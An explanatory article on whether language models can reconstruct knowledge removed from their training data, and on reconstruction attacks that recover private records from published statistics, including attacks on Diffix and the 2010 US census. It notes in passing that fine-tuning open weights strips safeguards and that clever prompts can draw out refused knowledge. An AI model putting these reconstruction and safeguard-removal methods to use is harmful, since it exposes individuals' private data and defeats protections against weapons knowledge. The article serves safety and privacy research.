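# How much withheld knowledge a model can reconstruct from its retained training data

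## What it means to withhold knowledge from a model

Withholding knowledge from an AI model means removing the sources of that knowledge from the training data before training, so that the model never learns it. Developers do this with text that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and they use similar methods on personal data and abusive material. The remaining data may still imply or partly cover what they removed, and it is hard to predict how much a model can recover from it.

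### Why developers filter before training

A large language model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes how developers build one. They first gather and clean a corpus, the text or other data that the model will learn from. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in the corpus, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. After weeks or months, this produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers adjust the base model using chosen examples and rewards for good answers. Models learn to refuse dangerous requests mostly at this stage.

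A model that refuses to share knowledge still has it, and may reveal it in response to a cleverly worded prompt. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that removing it later is difficult. If a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on data they choose. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that this consistently undoes existing safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer. A company that keeps its weights private can also use classifiers to screen a model's inputs and outputs, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) mentions, but a person running a downloaded copy can switch those off.

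Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model after training. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said it experimented with filtering in 2025 because existing unlearning methods can struggle to eliminate harmful content without impairing other capabilities. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls stringent filtering one of the most promising safeguards for open models because undoing it often takes much more computing, but the institute's own tests on protein models found the protection "not necessarily durable". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists shared filters against weapons-relevant content among its priorities.

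It is harder to establish what companies remove. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI, in the documentation for its 2025 open-weight model, said it had filtered out harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated removal of near-duplicates, unnecessary personal data and sexual content, and leaves filters for specific harms to future work.

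### A deleted document, a train ticket and a hotel bill

Suppose a company does not want a model to know where its directors met on 3 March, so it deletes the minutes, which name Lyon, from the training corpus. One director's train ticket to Lyon for 2 March and her hotel bill for that night remain. Neither mentions a meeting, but anyone who has both and knows that the directors met on the 3rd will guess Lyon and will probably be right.

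Withheld knowledge is a fact or skill whose sources someone has deliberately removed from the corpus, such as the place of the meeting. The retained data is everything left, including the ticket and the bill. The removal is called redaction, or filtering when an automatic rule or classifier does it. Redaction can remove a whole document or a single passage. Removing single passages can be useful because unwanted text often sits inside otherwise benign documents, as Rathi and Radford point out. Redaction can also remove only a training target, so that the words stay in the model's input but training never corrects its predictions of them. Reconstruction means recovering withheld knowledge from the retained data, exactly or in part. Partial reconstruction matters because even "somewhere in the south-east of France" would help a person looking for the meeting.

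The ticket and the bill stay in the training data because most filters check one document at a time, and neither document reveals Lyon by itself. Inferring Lyon requires both documents and the date, which might come from anywhere.

### Five ways the knowledge can reappear

Suppose the company trains a model on the retained data, asks it where the directors met, and gets the answer "Lyon". This answer has at least five possible explanations.

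The most mundane explanation for a model knowing something that was withheld is that the filter missed a copy. For example, a director might have pasted the minutes of a meeting into an email, changing the layout so that the filter's rule no longer matched. This happens a lot. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected passages that a model could complete word for word, deleted every exact match from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the passages. When they also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. Many of the passages had remained in the corpus as near-duplicates or in shorter pieces. Casper and colleagues add that nobody knows whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering. If they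 do, a larger model could learn from a missed copy that was too rare to teach a smaller one.

A model can also deduce a withheld answer from retained facts. If one document records that the directors met in the hotel where the finance director was staying, and her bill carries the hotel's address, the two together show where the directors met. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example. Carlos is going to Susan's house for a party on Thursday, and Susan lives in Philadelphia, so Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday. The paper also notes that this conclusion may be false, since Carlos might join by video call. Deduction from incomplete records usually gives a probable answer, which is enough for many purposes.

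The model may also have pieced the answer together from fragments that are each inconclusive. Taxi receipts, a restaurant booking and a complaint about the weather, for example, are each weak evidence of where someone was. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) showed in *Connecting the Dots* that a model can combine such evidence through training alone. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances between a place labelled "City 50337" and known cities, all at least 2,000 km away from it. Afterwards, the model could often identify the place as Paris and answer questions about its country and food, without writing out any reasoning or having the distances in its prompt. The ability was unreliable, particularly when smaller models had to learn complex structures. Pretraining also helped, because the model had already learned a great deal about Paris. It only had to link a label to a familiar city,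 which is probably much easier than piecing together something wholly new.

A capable enough model might need no trace of the meeting. It could use where the directors live, which trains run and their preference for starting at ten to work out that Lyon is the only city that suits everyone. This is fresh reasoning, and the clearest cases are in mathematics, where a model that never saw the proof of a theorem finds one from the axioms. The line between fresh reasoning and deduction is blurred, but roughly, deduction uses a few particular facts that point to the withheld item, while fresh reasoning uses general knowledge that any useful corpus would contain. A filter that looks for a topic would find nothing to remove in the second case. The ability to reason also improves after the training data are fixed. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers have made large gains by letting models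 write out intermediate steps before they answer.

Finally, the model may receive the knowledge later, when a user pastes the minutes into the prompt, a search tool fetches them, or a new owner of the weights trains the model on them. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) is named after the first case, in which removed knowledge returns through the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models, trained on data with hazardous biology filtered out, could still use such information when a prompt contained it.

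A model reconstructs withheld knowledge only when it arrives at it through deduction, assembly or fresh reasoning. An experimenter therefore has to rule out copies that the filter missed and information supplied later, such as an answer in the prompt. Otherwise the test may measure the quality of the filter or the model's ability to read. Ruling these out is difficult. Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which filtering proved ineffective for gpt-oss, an OpenAI model whose documentation describes the removal of biosecurity material. They suspect that the details of implementation matter, and they criticize developers' documents for often omitting how much data the filter removed. Without that information, an outsider cannot tell whether the model reconstructed the knowledge or learned it from text the filter missed. Rathi and Radford recall that early language models sometimes seemed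 to have knowledge that was absent from their training data. Missed copies are the first explanation to suspect, because unwanted text often appears in otherwise benign documents.

### Reconstruction is different from extraction

Much research on what models reveal concerns extraction, which means getting a model to output text that was in its training data. Liu and colleagues count text as extracted only if the model completes it and someone shows that it was in the training set. To test completion in their main experiments, they took sequences of 50 tokens, gave the model the first 25, and checked whether its most probable continuation matched the other 25 exactly.

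Reconstruction requires the withheld item to be absent from the retained data, whereas recall requires a copy to remain there. The model's output alone therefore cannot settle which has happened. If the model reproduces three sentences of the minutes word for word, a copy almost certainly survived, because a long and irregular text is very unlikely to be inferred exactly. If it outputs "Lyon" in its own words, both remain possible. Some completions involve neither recall nor reconstruction. Liu and colleagues found that their retrained models could finish sequences that merely counted upwards or repeated a pattern, which anyone could do without having seen the source. A test of reconstruction therefore also needs a baseline for how well one could guess the item without the retained data.

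The remedies also differ. Removing duplicates makes a model less likely to memorise a passage, which is the reason the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives for doing it. But it doesn't remove a hotel bill that occurs only once.

### Strings, facts, skills and domains

How easily a model can reconstruct withheld information depends on the kind of information. A verbatim string, such as a password or a phone number, is easy to search for but hard to infer. Bogen and colleagues observe that a model might still produce a deleted phone number because it has learned what phone numbers look like, but there are ten million seven-digit numbers, so the chance of producing the right one is negligible unless the retained data narrow the possibilities.

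A fact is hard to remove from a training corpus because people can word it in countless ways, so no search finds every statement of it, and because other facts imply it. If developers delete every sentence that names a country's capital, the corpus will still contain text that places the country's parliament, embassies and ministries in one city.

A skill is spread across many documents, some that show examples of it and others that exercise only parts of it. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained a chess model on whole games but dropped the training targets wherever a player had to answer a check. At such positions the model put about half of its probability on moves that ignored the check, against 2% for a model trained with all the targets. Yet its most probable legal reply was the move actually played in 64% of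 positions, close to the other model's 68% and far above the 30% expected by chance. The model therefore had part of the skill. It had learned most of the judgement about which reply is good, but had hardly learned when the rule applies.

A whole domain, such as a branch of biology or a programming language, includes facts, skills and the vocabulary that connects them. Casper and colleagues read the evidence so far as showing that filtering out entire scientific or engineering domains can build durable safeguards, while filtering out niche scientific topics, or simple tendencies such as toxicity, has not. A likely reason is that removing only a niche topic leaves related material in the corpus, from which a model can reconstruct what was removed. Filtering out the related material as well removes useful knowledge, and for some subjects it is unclear whether anyone can separate the useful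 knowledge from the harmful, as with defence and attack in computer security.

### Whether anyone can set a limit in advance

Removing more data can also remove knowledge the model needs for other subjects. Shumailov and colleagues give a toy example in which a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. If a developer deletes everything about tigers, "big" and "striped" must stay because the model needs them to deal with zebras. A user can then reintroduce the concept of a tiger by mentioning a big, striped cat. Bogen and colleagues use the example of Spiderman, where a thorough purge would extend to comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue. A developer has to decide where to stop, but may not be able to know before training what the model could reconstruct from the data that remains.

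A real limit would be a guarantee that no model trained on the retained data recovers the withheld item with a probability more than a stated amount above the baseline. Experiments cannot provide this guarantee, because training one model on filtered data and questioning it shows only what that model recovered when asked in that way. A stronger model trained on the same data may recover more. Bogen and colleagues conclude that removing data gives no guarantee about outputs, because nobody fully understands how the explicit content of a corpus relates to the patterns a model learns from it. Casper and colleagues still consider it an open problem whether unsafe capabilities can emerge, in practical settings, from data that a filter has approved as benign.

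Statisticians have worked for decades on an older version of this problem. A census office that publishes tables but keeps the individual returns secret needs to know what the tables reveal about the returns. This work has produced theorems on reconstructing databases from statistics and on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the distribution of an algorithm's output. A database is simpler than a corpus of text because the secret is in a known row and column, which makes the question exact enough to answer with a proof.

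## Recovering a database from noisy statistics

Suppose a hospital keeps a database with one secret bit per patient, 1 if the patient has a certain disease and 0 if not. It never releases individual bits, but it answers questions about totals, such as how many patients over 40 have the disease. Exact totals can reveal an individual's bit. *What is Aggregate?* (2021), a course chapter based on teaching material by Jonathan Ullman and Adam Smith, describes an employer who learns from a health insurer that 417 of the employees who joined before 10 December have lupus, as do 418 of those who joined before 11 December. If only one person joined on 10 December, the employer knows that this person has lupus.

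The obvious remedy is to add noise, changing each total slightly at random before releasing it. An error of two or three in either total would have hidden the difference. In *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (2003), Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out how large the errors must be when someone can ask many questions. They did this by designing reconstruction attacks, which recover individual records from published statistics. According to *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020), this discovery led directly to the definition of differential privacy.

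### Answers to every possible question

In Dinur and Nissim's model, the database is a string of n bits, one per row. A query specifies a subset of the rows, and the true answer is the number of ones in that subset. The curator, who holds the database, gives an answer within E of the true one. The attacker knows E, and the attacker's only side information is which row belongs to which patient.

Suppose the attacker gets an answer for each of the 2ⁿ possible subsets. The attacker then searches all 2ⁿ possible databases for one whose count for every subset is within E of the curator's answer. At least one database fits, because the true one does. Dinur and Nissim proved that any database that fits differs from the true one in at most 4E places.

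The proof in *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* (Dwork, Smith and colleagues, 2017) needs only two of the queries. The first counts the ones among all rows whose true bit is 0. The true count is 0, so the curator's answer is at most E, and a candidate that fits has at most 2E ones in those rows, each of them a mistake. The second counts the ones among all rows whose true bit is 1. If there are k such rows, the curator's answer is at least k − E, so the candidate has at least k − 2E ones there and is wrong about at most 2E of those k rows. The candidate therefore makes at most 4E mistakes in all. The attacker does not know which two subsets these are, but a candidate has to fit the answers for every subset, including these two.

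For example, suppose the hospital has 1,000 patients, 300 of whom have the disease, and E is 10. For the subset of 700 healthy patients, the curator's answer is at most 10, so the candidate marks at most 20 of them as ill. For the 300 ill patients, the answer is at least 290, so the candidate marks at least 280 of them as ill. At most 40 bits are therefore wrong, and at least 960 are right. The baseline of guessing that nobody has the disease would get 700 right.

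Even with E at 50, which is 5% of the number of patients, the attacker still recovers at least 80% of the bits. *What is Aggregate?* uses the same bound to work out how much error is needed to limit an attacker's accuracy. If the curator wants to keep every attacker below 60% accuracy, at least one answer has to be off by 100 or more out of 1,000, which would make that answer useless for most purposes.

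Nobody could carry out this attack on 1,000 patients, since 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has 302 digits. But the theorem still rules out the "noisy table" that many statisticians wanted, a single release from which anyone could work out good approximate answers to questions not fixed in advance. In *The Price of Privacy and the Limits of LP Decoding*, Dwork, McSherry and Talwar (2007) recall frequent pleas for such a table. If it gave accurate answers for all subsets, it would contain almost the whole database, however much its maker had scrambled it.

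### A realistic number of questions

Dinur and Nissim's second attack needs only about n log² n queries, each on a random subset that includes any given row with probability one half. However, it requires the curator's errors to be well below √n. The attacker then recovers almost all the bits in polynomial time, so the work grows like a fixed power of n instead of doubling with every extra row.

The attack is fast because it uses linear programming, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. The attacker replaces each unknown bit with an unknown number between 0 and 1. If the curator answers 212 for some subset and E is 10, the numbers in that subset must add up to between 202 and 222. Every answer adds a condition like this, and the true bits satisfy all of them, so a solution exists. The attacker takes any solution and rounds each number to 0 or 1.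 A rounded bit is wrong only if the number was at least one half away from the true bit, so a solution that is close to the truth overall gives few wrong bits.

A solution far from the truth cannot satisfy the conditions, because its errors make its counts too inaccurate. Consider a candidate made of zeros and ones that is wrong in m places. A random subset contains about half of those places. Each wrong 1 in the subset raises the candidate's count by one, and each wrong 0 lowers it by one. These errors rarely cancel exactly, just as a long run of coin tosses rarely gives equal numbers of heads and tails. Even when the two kinds of error are equally common, the candidate's count typically differs from the true count by about √m/2. The curator's answer is within E of the truth, so a difference above 2E rules the candidate out. If E is 10 and m is 10,000, the difference is typically about 50,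 and a single random query rules the candidate out roughly two times in three.

The number of queries has to grow with n because the attacker must rule out every bad candidate at once, and there may be nearly 2ⁿ of them. *What is Aggregate?* does the calculation for 20n random queries. If a candidate has at least 256E² wrong bits, each query rules it out with probability at least one tenth. The chance that it passes all 20n queries is then at most 0.9 to the power 20n, which is less than 2⁻²ⁿ. There are at most 2ⁿ bad candidates, so the probability that any of them passes is below 2⁻ⁿ. A slightly more careful version of the argument covers the fractional solutions that linear programming finds.

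In a database of 1,000,000 people where half have a 1, a random subset has about 500,000 rows, so a typical answer is about 250,000. Here √n is 1,000, or 0.4% of a typical answer, and errors well below that are too small to protect the bits. According to the same chapter, √n is also the scale of ordinary sampling error. If the million people were a random sample from a larger population, chance would move the counts by about this much. Reducing the errors below √n therefore helps an attacker a great deal but adds very little for a researcher studying that population.

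### Blatant non-privacy

Dwork, McSherry and Talwar call a curator's method blatantly non-private if it lets an attacker produce a database that matches the true one in all but a vanishing fraction of entries as n grows. The *Exposed!* survey sets the threshold at 90% of the bits and notes that any other constant close to 1 would do. The researchers deliberately chose an extreme standard of failure. People disagree about what privacy requires, but hardly anyone would defend a method that reveals 90% of the secret bits.

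The definition also requires the attack to work for every possible string of bits, including one the curator produced by tossing coins. The survey uses this requirement to distinguish reconstruction from learning general facts. Someone who reads that smoking causes cancer can make a better guess about a particular smoker's health, whether or not that smoker was in the study. General facts don't help an attacker guess coin tosses, so an attacker who recovers them must have learned them from the curator's answers.

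Noise of order √n can be enough to prevent this reconstruction. Dinur and Nissim showed that, if the bits look random to the attacker beforehand, noise of roughly √T can protect them from an attacker limited to T steps of computation. *What is Aggregate?* gives a simpler construction, in which the curator draws a random fifth of the records, answers every query from that sample alone and multiplies each count by five. In the example with a million people, a count of 250,000 is typically off by just under 1,000. The answers contain no information about people outside the sample, so an attacker can at best learn the sampled fifth exactly and guess the rest, which leaves about 40% of the bits wrong.

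But the people in the sample may have lost all their privacy. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* concludes that "preventing reconstruction attacks does not mean preserving privacy." The √n result is a minimum that a curator has to meet, and meeting it does not make a method safe. Some attacks with a more modest aim, such as finding out whether a particular person is in the database, succeed even when the noise is larger than √n.

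### Faster attacks, and answers that are mostly right

A curator might try to defeat the attack by answering some questions wildly wrongly and the rest accurately. Dwork, McSherry and Talwar found that the attack still works as long as fewer than about 23.9% of the answers are wildly wrong and the others have errors well below √n. Their queries are weighted sums, with weights drawn at random from a normal distribution, and the attacker needs only a fixed multiple of n of them. Because the wrong answers may have errors of any size, the attacker can't require every condition to hold. The linear program instead finds the database whose answers have the smallest total distance from the curator's.

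A wrong database can fit the answers better than the true one only if the queries with wild answers account for at least half of the total difference between the two databases. This takes the fewest wild answers when they fall on the queries where the databases differ most. The threshold follows because, for numbers drawn from a normal distribution, the largest 23.9% by absolute value make up half of the total absolute value. Above the threshold, a curator who sees the queries before choosing the errors can make the linear program return any database.

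With unlimited computing time, an attacker can succeed whenever slightly more than half of the answers are accurate. If exactly half are accurate, the curator can prevent this with a method described in *New Efficient Attacks on Statistical Disclosure Control Mechanisms* (Dwork and Yekhanin, 2008). The curator answers half of the queries from the true database and the other half from a copy with every bit flipped, so the attacker cannot tell a database of all zeros from one of all ones. Dwork, McSherry and Talwar proved that the attacker can still narrow the possibilities to a short list. If a tenth of the answers are accurate, for example, the attacker can list ten databases, at least one of which is nearly right.

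Dwork and Yekhanin replaced the original attack's random subsets with n fixed ones and reduced its worst-case running time from the order of n⁵ log⁴ n to n log n. The idea is easiest to see with queries that add some bits and subtract others. The plus and minus signs form a Hadamard matrix, a square table of signs that gives back n times the original numbers when applied twice. The attacker applies the table to the curator's n answers and divides by n, which returns the secret bits plus some leftover error. If each answer was off by at most E, the squares of the leftover errors add up to at most E². A bit comes out wrong after rounding only if its leftover error is at least one half, which adds at least one quarter to that sum, so at most 4E² bits are wrong.

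The attacker can compute each of these queries from two ordinary subset counts, which doubles the possible error and raises the bound to 16E². Suppose the curator of the million-person database rounds every count to the nearest hundred, so that E is 50. Rounding changes a count of 250,000 by at most 0.02%, which wouldn't matter to anyone using the table. The attacker gets at most 40,000 bits wrong, so recovers at least 96% of the database.

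*Optimal Reconstruction from Linear Queries* (Filmus, Moran and Nesterova, 2026) studies a version of this attack in which the secret is a point in d-dimensional space. The attacker names a direction, and the curator reports how far along it the point lies, with an error of at most δ. Even with unlimited questions, the attacker cannot guarantee an error below √(2d/(d+1)) times δ, which approaches 1.41δ in high dimensions, because the curator can always choose answers that fit several well-separated points equally well. Getting close to this limit takes a number of questions that grows exponentially with d, so here too the strongest guarantees are impractical to achieve.

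### The attack on Diffix

The start-up Aircloak sold a system called Diffix that let analysts ask unlimited questions of a private database and added noise to every count. From December 2017 to May 2018, the company offered prizes of up to $5,000 to anyone who could break it. Cohen and Nissim (2019) report in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* that they broke it with linear programming. They believe this was the first successful attack of its kind on a commercial system built to protect privacy.

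Diffix added a further layer of noise for each condition in a query, which happened to protect it against the textbook attack. To ask about a random subset, an attacker would normally list its members one by one, and a list of n/2 members would bring noise of order √n. Cohen and Nissim instead picked out a random-looking half of the records with a single condition. It multiplied the client number by a prime, raised the result to a power such as 0.7, and included the client if a certain decimal digit was less than 5. Different primes, powers and digits gave them 3,500 such subsets.

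Cohen and Nissim attacked a table of 827 real loans from a Czech bank. They knew the client numbers and queried the table through Diffix, which added noise with a standard deviation, or typical size, of 4 to its answers. They targeted four ranges of client numbers, containing 73, 110, 130 and 142 loans. In the first three ranges they looked for loans with status "C", and in the last for loans with status "A". They recovered all 455 bits correctly. This agrees with the theory, since the noise was smaller than √n, which is between about 8.5 and 12 for these ranges, and they had more than 20 answers per record.

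In simulations with 100 records and 2,550 queries, average accuracy stayed above 99% until the standard deviation of the noise reached 5, and above 95% until it reached 7. With the standard deviation fixed at 4, about 1,150 queries were enough for 95% accuracy and 2,050 for 99%. Each linear program took less than four seconds to solve on a laptop.

The contest rules let researchers take side information, such as the client numbers, straight from the full datasets, so Cohen and Nissim also simulated an attacker who did not have the numbers. Out of 100 possible client numbers, 12 were in use, and the attack found 11 of them with no false positives.

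Aircloak responded by forbidding arithmetic on columns that identify individuals. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* (2020) describes how Travis Dick, Matthew Joseph and Zachary Schutzman got round this in a second contest. They used the pickup latitude of taxi rides, which Diffix did not treat as identifying because many rows had the value zero. They recovered passengers' payment methods with over 95% accuracy. They also recovered about 90% of the social security numbers in full by attacking one digit at a time. Aircloak then restricted the query language again. Each repair blocked one way of choosing subsets, but Diffix still gave the many accurate answers that made the attacks possible.

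### When the theorems apply

All of these results require many accurate answers, though an attacker with more answers can tolerate larger errors. The *Exposed!* survey gives a bound that connects Dinur and Nissim's two attacks. With m random queries, an attacker can tolerate errors of up to a small multiple of √(n log(m/n)), so extra queries add little tolerance until their number becomes extremely large. Older results also treat the size of the errors as given. *Reconstruction Limits for Repeated Differentially Private Aggregates* (2026) points out that under a fixed differential privacy budget, the number of releases determines the noise on each one, so a curator cannot release an unlimited number of accurate answers.

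The original proofs also require a limit on the size of every error. Most real noise has no such limit, since a normal distribution occasionally produces very large values. For Diffix, Cohen and Nissim used a linear program that minimises the total error. They also ran simulations with Dinur and Nissim's version, which assumes a maximum error. A high maximum allowed more wrong databases and lowered accuracy, while a maximum of 2.5 standard deviations often left the program with no solution. Unbounded noise therefore makes the attack less convenient, but it seriously hinders the attacker only if enough answers are far off.

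Finally, the attacker has to know which rows each answer covers, and the subsets have to be varied enough. Kasiviswanathan, Rudelson and Smith (2012), in *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks*, showed that the attack can still work on real statistics, where the attacker can't choose the rows. If the attacker knows everyone's age, postcode and other public details, a table of disease by age and postcode is a set of sums over known subsets. They extended the method to the error rates of classifiers and the coefficients of regression models. This works because a secret bit has only two possible values, so any formula that adds up one term per person can be rewritten as a weighted sum of the bits. De (2011), in *Lower bounds in differential privacy*, showed that for tables of this kind the attack still works when a small constant fraction of the entries are wildly wrong.

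Some statistics reveal much less to an attacker. A plain histogram, which puts each person in exactly one group, can be made private with noise far below √n. The risk depends on whether two databases that disagree in many places can still give nearly the same answers to all the queries. If they can, no amount of computing will tell them apart. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) similarly objects to broad readings of Dinur and Nissim's work because a given set of published statistics may fit several databases, or a very large number of them. Official tables are more varied than a single histogram and less varied than random subsets, so someone has to try the attack to find out how much they reveal, as the US Census Bureau did in 2018.

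## The reconstruction of the 2010 US census

In 2018 the US Census Bureau decided to change how it protected its tables, because its researchers had rebuilt individual records from the tables of the 2010 census. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) later described the attack in a long technical report, *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, and Abowd and colleagues (2025) published a shorter version in the *Harvard Data Science Review*. They call it the first demonstration backed by a national statistical agency that the kind of reconstruction Dinur and Nissim predicted works on a flagship publication.

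The Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, in 180 sets of tables. Most of the tables gave figures for individual census blocks, the smallest area the Bureau uses. About 6.2 million blocks were inhabited, and some had only one resident. US law forbids the Bureau from publishing anything that identifies a particular person's answers.

### How the Bureau protected the 2010 tables

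The Bureau protected the data mainly by swapping households. It took a sample of households, paired each with a nearby household that had the same number of people and the same number of adults, and exchanged their locations in its file. It favoured households that seemed easy to identify, such as those in very small blocks or with a member whose race was unique in the block. It then computed all its tables from the swapped file.

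The Bureau swapped households so that a reader who finds one Asian woman in a block's tables cannot be certain that she lives there, and its documentation warned users against drawing conclusions from counts of one or two. But swapping only a few households creates little doubt. Abowd and colleagues point out that at a swap rate of 1%, any given record has a 99% chance of being unaltered. Someone with good outside data could also undo some swaps by noticing that a household fits a neighbouring block better than its own, though the researchers did not try this.

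The Bureau also grouped ages and replaced some values with synthetic ones for people in group quarters (shared accommodation rather than private households). Beyond that, it relied on aggregation, assuming that totals are safer than individual records. Its sample of anonymous individual records covered 10% of the population and identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people, but its tables had no minimum population. If someone can turn the tables back into records, the Bureau in effect published a record of everyone in the country, including the block where each person lived.

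### From tables to records

The researchers used 34 of the table sets, 18 for blocks and 16 for tracts, which are groups of blocks. From these they tried to recover five variables for every person: block, sex, age, race and ethnicity, which the census records as Hispanic or not Hispanic.

The published tables distinguish 2 sexes, 103 ages or age groups, 63 combinations of races, and 2 ethnicities, which makes 25,956 kinds of person. Let x list how many residents of each kind a given block has. Every published count is the sum of some of the entries in x, so the counts together form the equation Ax = c, where c lists the published counts and each row of A has a 1 for every kind of person included in the corresponding count and a 0 for every other kind. A reconstruction is any solution in which every entry of x is a non-negative whole number.

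Suppose a census block has four residents. The table of sex by age lists two women aged 30–34 and two men aged 40–44. The table of race lists three Black residents and one Asian resident. The sex-by-age table for Black residents lists one woman aged 30–34 and both men. If b and a are the numbers of Black and Asian women in that age group, then b + a = 2 and b = 1, so a = 1. The sex-by-age table for Hispanic residents lists one person, a woman aged 30–34, and the table of race by ethnicity shows that the block's one Hispanic resident is Asian. The block therefore contains a Hispanic Asian woman, a non-Hispanic Black woman and two non-Hispanic Black men, and no other set of four people fits the tables.

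Sometimes the block tables fit more than one reconstruction. Suppose instead that one of the women and one of the men are Black and the other two are Asian. One woman and one man are Hispanic, and of these two, one is Black and the other is Asian. Then either the Black woman and the Asian man are Hispanic, or the Asian woman and the Black man are. A tract table might show which is correct, for example if it lists no Hispanic Black men aged 40–44 anywhere in the tract.

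A real block has 25,956 unknowns, one for each kind of person, but the block tables the researchers used contain fewer than 800 independent statistics, so the equations alone have a great many solutions. But a count of people cannot be negative, so a published zero rules out every kind of person it would have included, and the tables for a small block are mostly zeros. The researchers gave the equations to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, and accepted whatever solution it found, without trying to pick the most plausible one when several fitted.

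The census reconstruction was easier in one respect than the attacks on noisy answers that Dinur and Nissim studied. The Census Bureau had swapped some records but added no noise to the counts, so every equation derived from the counts held exactly for the swapped file.

### Proving that a reconstruction is exact

An attacker can check whether a solution is correct without seeing any confidential data. To do this, the attacker uses the solver to search for a second solution that differs from the first as much as possible. If no different solution exists, the first is the only set of records that fits the tables. The Bureau computed the tables from its swapped file, so that file also fits them and, in that case, must be identical to the solution.

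Abowd and colleagues turned this into a measure called solution variability. For a block with N residents, they compare two solutions by adding up the absolute differences between their counts of each kind of person. The sum is at most 2N, which means the solutions have no record in common. Solution variability is the largest sum the solver can find, as a percentage of 2N. The measure is strict because it treats a record with one wrong value as wholly wrong. In the ambiguous block above, the two solutions agree on everyone's sex, age group and race but disagree on everyone's ethnicity. The block has 4 residents and the sum is 8, so solution variability is 100%.

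In 70% of inhabited blocks, every reconstructed record is exact, and an attacker can verify this from public tables alone. These blocks averaged about 22 people each and held about 97 million in total, a little under a third of the population. Nationwide, at most 20.1% of the reconstructed records could have any wrong value.

Both results count age in groups. The block tables give the number of males and females in each of 38 age groups, which are single years up to 21 and mostly ranges of two to five years after that. The reconstruction can therefore be wrong only about race and ethnicity. The true error is probably well below 20.1%, since the researchers loosened the conditions from the tract tables to make the problem solvable for the whole country. They also left out 159 block tables and 68 tract tables, and adding a table can only reduce the number of solutions.

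In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) objected to the Bureau's earlier results, arguing that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and that each would give people different identities. He asked for proof that the reconstruction was unique or that most reconstructions agreed. Such proof now exists for 70% of blocks. The other blocks may have many reconstructions, but the bound limits how much those reconstructions can differ. His objection still holds for exact ages above 21, which the block tables do not determine.

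### From a record to a name

A reconstructed record describes a person without naming them, for example a non-Hispanic Asian woman aged 30–34 living on a certain block. To name her, an attacker needs side information, such as a marketing database with names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. The attacker looks for someone in the database with the same block, sex and age as the record, and copies the record's race and ethnicity into that person's entry. Abowd and colleagues call this a putative re-identification. It is confirmed if the race and ethnicity match that person's original census return.

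The study simulated two attackers. One had data the Bureau bought from four companies around 2010. The purchased data covered 289 million people, but only about 106 million entries agreed with the census on the person's identity, block, sex and age group. The other attacker, who represented someone with excellent outside data, had an extract from the census itself with each person's identity, block, sex and age, but not race or ethnicity.

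The Bureau's first published results gave national totals. Using the purchased data, it confirmed re-identifications for about 17% of the population. Using the extract, it made 238 million putative re-identifications and confirmed roughly 180 million of them, or 58% of the population, according to the blog post *Shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021). John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, called the results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming."

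The later version emphasizes a much smaller group of 3.4 million people. Each lived in a block that was reconstructed exactly, was the only person in it with their combination of sex and age group, and differed in race or ethnicity from the block's most common combination. The attack inferred their race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy. Errors remain despite the exact reconstruction because the attack reproduces the file after swapping, while the researchers checked the results against the file from before swapping.

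### How many matches chance produces

The best-known criticism came from Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) at the University of Minnesota. In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, they noted that the Bureau had reported how often its reconstructed records matched real people but had never calculated how often made-up records would. In the version they examined, 46.48% of reconstructed records matched someone in the same block on exact age, sex, race and ethnicity.

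They simulated 10,000 blocks with realistic sizes and filled them with people whose ages and sexes they drew at random from the national distribution. They then drew 10,000 more combinations of age and sex, looked for each one in every block, and found a match 52.6% of the time. The rate is high because most people live in fairly large blocks. The average person's block had about 250 residents, and a random combination has a 75.8% chance of matching someone in a block that size. For race and ethnicity, they gave everyone the most common combination in the block, which is right for 77.8% of people. Multiplying 52.6% by 77.8% gives 40.9%, not far below the Bureau's 46.48%.

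They also noticed that the Bureau's match rate was three times higher in large blocks than in small ones, although small blocks should be the easiest to reconstruct. Chance explains this well, because a large block is more likely to contain any given kind of person.

Abowd and colleagues reply that the simulation counted matches too generously. It counted a guess as correct if the block contained at least one person who fit, so the same person could match many guesses. If a block has one woman aged 34 and ten of the guesses are "woman, 34", the simulation counts ten matches. The Bureau removed each person from the comparison after the first match, so it would have counted one. The 52.6% is therefore too high as a baseline for the Bureau's figure, though the pair were right that the Bureau should have published a baseline.

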